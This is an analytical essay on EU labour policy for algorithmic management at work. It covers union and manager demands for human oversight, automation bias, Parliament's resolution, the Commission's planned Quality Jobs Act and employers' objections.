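Eurocadres defines its constituency broadly enough to include both the engineer and her head of department. He has to decide whether to trust her score, and he has a score of his own, perhaps based on how quickly his department fills vacancies. A manager in this position needs more than a formal power to overrule the software. If he uses that power and the engineer he promotes does badly, everyone can see that he ignored the recommendation, but nobody will ask him why if he follows it.

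In 2022, the ETUC demanded protection for human decision-makers who depart from a system's result, along with training and the necessary authority. Its 2025 resolution added the concern that, without clear liability rules, responsibility for harm could fall on the workers who operate AI systems instead of the companies that develop them and decide to use them. The two concerns are linked for managers, since the person who signs a decision is the easiest to blame.

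The time available for oversight gets less attention than it should. The head of department could have had excellent training and full authority but still only six minutes for each engineer. The platform directive comes closest to addressing this by requiring sufficient staff, and a similar rule would strengthen Parliament's recommendations.

CEC European Managers, the separate and smaller organisation for managers, likewise says in its *Reply to the First-Phase Consultation under Article 154 TFEU* (2026) that managers are directly exposed to AI as workers and are also responsible for introducing it in a socially responsible way. The organisation's president, Maxime Legrand, said at a debate in April that companies often ask managers to rely on algorithmic systems without proper training, but that no manager can answer for a decision he or she does not understand. The organisation's *AI at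 work* (2026) reports that he praised Parliament's principles of human control, transparency and the right to contest decisions. He also warned that companies would not apply legislation that was too complex.

CEC European Managers' best-known demand is the "right to a human manager", which it promoted in *77% of EU Workers Want Managers Involved in AI Design and Execution* (2025). The demand has public support, since 74 per cent of respondents in the spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey favoured a ban on fully automated decisions. The title is less reliable, because according to the text the 77 per cent wanted managers, leaders and employees to be involved, and Parliament cites the figure as support for involving workers.

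A right to a human manager is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the engineer had a human manager and he approved the list. The ETUC's demands are more useful to her because they specify what the human must do: apply agreed criteria, give reasons beyond the score and submit the decision to review. CEC similarly insists on training and on real rather than symbolic oversight. The two organisations differ here more in emphasis than in substance. CEC wants the rules to be workable for companies, while the ETUC is more willing to ban practices outright.

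### Do people simply follow the machine?

All these proposals assume that a human will sometimes disagree with the software. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust automated advice too much, even when other information contradicts it. If managers nearly always follow the recommendation, human oversight adds some delay but little protection. It may even make things worse, because a manager's signature lets the employer present an automated decision as a human one.

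This objection is worth taking seriously. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's credit score was too low. Bank staff could have decided otherwise. The finding shows how much the score mattered, but it doesn't show that the banks were wrong to use it, since a low score may be a sound reason to refuse a loan.

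In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used automated risk profiles with discriminatory indicators, including nationality, and wrongly accused around 26,000 parents of fraud between 2012 and 2019. According to research the ETUC cites, officials treated the results as decisive despite warnings.

The ETUC presents this case alongside others that illustrate a different problem. In Serbia, social workers could not correct the data in an automated welfare system or override its decisions. In England, teachers had no meaningful way to intervene when an algorithm downgraded their pupils' exam results in 2020. These people lacked the power to overrule the system, rather than choosing to defer to it. Giving them that power would have helped, but in the Dutch case formal authority alone would probably not have been enough.

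All these examples come from public administration, and none measures how often managers follow a wrong recommendation about their staff. The closest workplace evidence is the OECD's survey of managers, some of whom could not follow their systems' logic. Someone who doesn't understand a recommendation has little basis for rejecting it. The European Parliamentary Research Service adds that systems which only assist managers often intensify work despite human oversight.

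The ETUC would make employers responsible for effective procedures against automation bias, including training and authority for those who oversee the system. The European Parliament also mentions the bias and insists that oversight must not be a mere formality, but its detailed recommendations contain no specific measure against automation bias beyond competence, training and authority for overseers.

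Training is the weakest part of this reply, since the ETUC offers no evidence that it makes managers more willing to disagree with a system. The duty to give reasons beyond the score is more promising. If the head of department had to write two sentences about each engineer, he would at least have to look at her work, and he might remember the four months of training. An employer could go further by asking managers for their own assessment before showing them the score, and by recording how often they depart from the recommendation. A rate of zero in 40 cases would give a court or a works council a reason to ask what the manager had contributed, though it would not prove that the software was wrong.

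Independent review is the better protection because it does not depend on the first manager thinking independently. The reviewer hears from the engineer herself and learns things that the software never recorded. But a reviewer can also defer to the score, especially if he works for the same department. The choice of reviewer therefore matters more than Parliament's recommendations suggest, and this is where the ETUC's demand for an independent body adds most.

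## From the unions' call to the Quality Jobs Act

Unions and the European Parliament can ask for a directive, but only the Commission can propose one. As of 7 December 2026, the Commission had not published the Quality Jobs Act. It was due to publish the act on 15 December, and unions were already asking it to rework the text, according to *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a report on Teraz.sk, the website of the Slovak news agency TASR.

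### How the EU makes a labour law

Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The request needs a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those who vote. The Commission may refuse but must give its reasons.

In social policy, the Commission must also complete its two consultations of the European social partners. If unions and employers then decide to negotiate an agreement, they have nine months to do so, unless they and the Commission extend the deadline. If they decide not to negotiate, the Commission can publish its proposal. Parliament and the Council of national ministers may amend the proposal, and both must approve it.

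The Council decides by qualified majority on working conditions, health and safety, and the consultation of workers. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Article 153 requires unanimity on some other subjects, including co-determination, which gives workers' representatives a share in the employer's decisions. In 2022 the ETUC demanded that employers reach an agreement with workers' representatives before monitoring staff. This might count as co-determination, in which case a single government could block it.

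EU rules to protect workers whose contracts end also require unanimity. A rule that only humans may dismiss people still has a better chance, because the Platform Work Directive contains a similar rule on closing workers' accounts and needed only a qualified majority.

The platform directive also gives an idea of how long such legislation takes. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to apply it. On the same timetable, a supermarket cashier would gain new rights under the Quality Jobs Act at the end of 2031.

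### Parliament asks for a "proposal"

Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wrote the report behind Parliament's request. In July 2025 all the political groups on the employment committee supported a draft regulatory framework, according to *Algorithmic management at work* by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. The committee adopted the report on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. It asked the Commission for a directive, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*.

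The full European Parliament approved the resolution on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The EPP, Buła's own group, had won an amendment removing the word "legislative" from the request for a proposal, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a ‘proposal’*. Parliament also wanted the Commission to carry out an impact assessment first, with separate tests of the effects on competitiveness and on small and medium-sized companies. Pape's statement that Parliament called for a directive therefore describes the committee's version better than the final one.

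The amendment changed little in law, because the word "legislative" would not have bound the Commission and the resolution still relied on Article 153, the basis the ETUC had chosen for its directive. It mattered more politically, because a Commission that preferred guidelines could now argue that guidelines were also a proposal. It also showed that the EPP, the largest group in Parliament, whose votes a directive would probably need, did not want to commit to binding law. The majority of 451 therefore shows strong support for EU action but may overstate support for a directive.

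The ETUC responded to the vote by calling for binding legislation on AI at work within the Quality Jobs Act.

### A careful reply from the Commission

According to the ETUC, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised binding legislation on AI and algorithmic management at its 2023 congress in Berlin. Her later instructions to Roxana Mînzatu, the vice-president responsible for the issue, were more cautious, mentioning "an initiative on algorithmic management" and "possible legislation on AI in the workplace". In September 2025 von der Leyen announced the Quality Jobs Act in her State of the Union speech.

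The European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026) records that the Commission answered Parliament on 10 March 2026, in a letter from the commissioner for interinstitutional relations. The Commission repeated its general commitment to respond to such requests "with a legislative act", subject to consultation of the social partners and the usual tests of proportionality and subsidiarity, but did not announce any particular law. It wanted to concentrate on enforcing and clarifying existing rules, and to consider "targeted complementary measures" where necessary. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes a parliamentary source who called the reply "real doublespeak".

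The history of the right to disconnect, meaning the right to ignore work messages outside working hours, justifies some of that suspicion. Parliament requested a directive on it in January 2021. Unions and employers then negotiated for 13 months, until the employers' organisations withdrew at the final stage, according to the ETUC. The Commission then consulted both sides twice, but five years after Parliament's request it had proposed nothing, despite the same general commitment. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the findings are now supposed to feed into the Quality Jobs Act.

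The letter was partly useful to the unions because the Commission acknowledged that the GDPR and the AI Act cover algorithmic management only in part. It added that neither law prevents the EU or its member states from adopting rules more favourable to workers. A government that opposes a directive can therefore call it unnecessary, but can hardly say that the two laws rule it out.

### Divided governments

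Employment ministers had debated the subject the day before. According to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*, Austria welcomed the forthcoming European framework, and the Netherlands supported the Commission's direction and praised its own experience of managing AI through social dialogue. Belgium, Sweden and Estonia opposed any initiative that lacked a solid justification.

Their reasons differed. Belgium preferred the International Labour Organization's framework to more European legislation. Sweden asked for an impact assessment, clear added value and enough flexibility for different national systems. Estonia wanted the Commission to study the effects of the Platform Work Directive first. Germany pointed out that the AI Act already has provisions on employment, but did not reject a new law.

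Accepting Estonia's request would mean giving up the Commission's timetable, because member states only had to apply the platform directive from 2 December 2026 and a serious study of its effects would need at least a year or two of experience. Sweden's conditions are easier to meet, since the Commission normally assesses the impact of major proposals and a directive leaves room for national differences.

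The sceptical countries are too few to stop a directive alone. Blocking a qualified majority on a Commission proposal generally takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Belgium, Sweden and Estonia have about 5 per cent, and adding Germany would raise that to roughly 24 per cent. They would still need another large country, such as France or Italy. But they could get concessions in return for their votes, especially if Germany joined them.

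### Two rounds of consultation

On 4 December 2025 the Commission opened the first consultation and published a policy paper called the Quality Jobs Roadmap. From the start, the Commission left open whether the Act would be one law or a package that was only partly legislative, according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting*. Twelve trade union organisations and 22 employers' organisations replied. In its January 2026 reply, the ETUC accepted the choice of subjects but argued that the Commission's document seriously underestimated the gaps in existing law.

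The second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. On AI, the European Commission said it wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. The ETUC again thought the consultation covered the right issues but complained that many of the options were not legislative. Its general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it".

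She has a point where the existing rules contain a gap. Better enforcement of the GDPR would help a worker whose employer ignores a request for her data, but not the cashier whose manager approved the rota himself, if no court treats the rota as an automated decision. Guidance could tell the manager to explain the rota to the cashier, but she could not sue him if he ignored the guidance.

Eurocadres does not seem to have published its own reply to either consultation, so its clearest statement remains its January 2024 call for a European directive on algorithmic management. CEC European Managers has warned that uniform solutions could overlook the circumstances of particular sectors and companies, especially where managers work under market pressure or with few resources. Support for EU action therefore does not necessarily extend to detailed rules, even among organisations that represent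 managers.

After the second consultation, unions and employers could have negotiated their own agreement. The Commission's plan to publish a proposal in December suggests that they did not.

### The employers' case and the replies

BusinessEurope (2026), the confederation of national business federations, considers new legislation on AI at work unnecessary. It lists ten EU laws that already apply, including the GDPR, the AI Act and directives on working time, workplace safety and equal treatment. It instead wants a tool that brings the existing requirements together for companies, investment in skills, and simpler guidance for small firms.

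A directive would overlap with some existing law. An employer who discriminates with the help of software already breaks equality law, and the AI Act already requires employers to inform staff about high-risk systems. If a directive required another notice and another risk assessment for the same program, companies would have more paperwork and workers would gain little. The Commission could avoid this by accepting one notice and one assessment under all the laws that apply.

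But a list of laws does not show that they cover every case. The Working Time Directive limits the cashier's hours, but does not entitle her to know why she lost her Saturday shift. The Platform Work Directive, also on BusinessEurope's list, does not apply to her. BusinessEurope's compliance tool would help her employer find the rules, but would give her no new rights.

An OECD survey supports both sides. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the tools surveyed are not AI, which is a strong argument against relying on the AI Act. But the survey also found that 67 per cent of firms in the United States use software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent in Europe, and Stan attributes the difference to the law. If that is right, European workers already have effective protection against one of the harshest uses of such software. However,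 this protection may come largely from national rules on discipline and dismissal, and a low rate of automated sanctions does not help someone who wants to correct a rating or a rota.

#### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's timing also weakens the employers' argument for now. The Act's duties for high-risk employment systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would postpone them by up to 16 months, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal leaves employment on the list of high-risk uses.

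This is a better argument for proposing a directive soon than for the directive itself. If the Quality Jobs Act takes as long as the platform directive did, the AI Act's employment rules will have applied for about four years before workers can use the new rules. The lasting problem is that the AI Act does not cover some software at all.

BusinessEurope fears that new duties would cancel out what companies gain from the Digital Omnibus and related simplification. The ETUC replies that simplification should make existing rules clearer and easier to enforce without eroding workers' rights. These aims are compatible in principle, because a rule that the cashier can have any important decision explained would be simpler than the current position, where it is disputed how much a manager must rely on a score before the GDPR applies.

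#### Scope, costs and small firms

BusinessEurope also points out that companies already use algorithmic management in their workflows, much of it without AI, and warns that new rules would disrupt those workflows. This weakens its case for relying on the AI Act, because the more of this software falls outside the definition of AI, the less of it the Act can regulate.

The concern about scope is still reasonable. Parliament wants to cover systems that only support decisions, and on a broad reading that could include a spreadsheet that adds up each cashier's sales. Lawmakers could limit the burden by linking the main duties to the effects on workers. An employer would then have to explain the spreadsheet when using it to set bonuses, but not when using it to order till rolls.

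BusinessEurope relies mostly on general figures in its argument about costs. It expected the EU economy to grow by 0.9 per cent in 2025, against 2.0 per cent in the United States. It also cites the Draghi report, a 2024 study of European competitiveness, for the claim that the EU enacted about 13,000 laws between 2019 and mid-2024 while the United States enacted about 3,000. BusinessEurope doesn't estimate what it would cost a company to explain its rota program, and these figures don't measure that cost, though they may show that Europe has too much regulation. Unions have a good reason to welcome Parliament's request for an impact assessment, because it could provide that estimate.

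BusinessEurope adds that 62 per cent of Europeans view robots and AI at work positively and that 70 per cent believe they improve productivity. The ETUC cites a survey in which 84 per cent want more protection of their privacy at work. These findings are compatible, since people can like a technology and still want rules for it. BusinessEurope's examples of useful AI, such as systems that reduce accidents or help people with disabilities, are mostly reasons to draft the bans carefully. A duty to tell staff about such a system would hardly stop an employer from using it.

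Small firms deserve more consideration. A shop with ten employees usually buys its rota program ready-made and has nobody who can explain how it works. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, because otherwise a worker could be sent back and forth between the shop and the supplier. They would also hold suppliers accountable for flawed systems. Beyond that, the directive could require suppliers to provide a plain explanation with the program. The shopkeeper could pass it on to his staff, and the supplier would need to write it only once for all its customers.

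Article 153 requires directives to avoid burdens that would hold back the creation and development of small and medium-sized companies. The EU doesn't have to exempt these companies, but the requirement makes the ETUC's demand for a full impact assessment by employers of every size harder to defend than the right to an explanation, which requires nothing of a small firm until someone asks for one.

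#### National labour models

BusinessEurope says that binding rules on social dialogue ignore the differences between national systems and the freedom of unions and employers to make their own agreements. Sweden's request for flexibility reflects a similar concern. In countries with strong unions, a detailed EU law could replace arrangements that both sides know and trust.

A directive with minimum standards need not do this. Under Article 153, a government may let unions and employers implement a directive through collective agreements if both ask. Not all Nordic unions want the EU to stay out, either. *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), published by Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, supports binding provisions. It quotes David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, who wants common rules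 for all sectors and says that genuine negotiations are impossible without information.

The employers' objection is stronger against rules that prescribe how to bargain than against a right to information, which supports almost any national system. A requirement to reach an agreement before monitoring staff, for example, would change the balance of power in countries where employers now make the final decision.

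BusinessEurope also rejects the Platform Work Directive as a model because it finds the directive too prescriptive and designed for a very specific kind of company. This is partly right, since an employer with a personnel department hardly needs a special contact person for blocked accounts. But a dismissed warehouse worker has as much reason as a courier to want a human decision, written reasons and a review. Aloisi and De Stefano want to extend the directive's lessons to conventional employment, and the Commission could do so without copying every procedure.

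### What the Act might contain

Mînzatu had hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. The date moved to 15 December, according to Teraz.sk. According to DLA Piper, the Commission had not yet confirmed in late August whether it would propose one directive for all subjects or several instruments. The Act could also combine binding rules on some subjects with guidance on others.

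The choice matters for AI at work because the other subjects, including subcontracting, heat and stress at work, and the management of restructuring, are just as controversial. In a single directive, a dispute over subcontracting could delay the rules on algorithms for years. A separate directive could move faster, but governments would find it easier to reject because they could not trade it against something else in the same text.

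The unions' priorities also differ. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, food production and hospitality demonstrated outside the Commission's headquarters. According to the EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers, their demands concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections. The three federations behind the rally said they would judge the Act by its rules on subcontracting and labour intermediaries. The Commission could therefore satisfy an important part of the union movement without doing much about algorithms.

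If the Commission proposes binding rules on algorithms, they would probably include rights to information and human oversight, and limits on monitoring, judging by the aims it described in July. These would meet several of the demands of the ETUC and Parliament. The Commission's summary of its aims for AI does not mention collective bargaining, outside experts paid by the employer or independent review of decisions. The unions may have to seek those through amendments in Parliament and the Council, where the EPP and the sceptical governments will also have a say.
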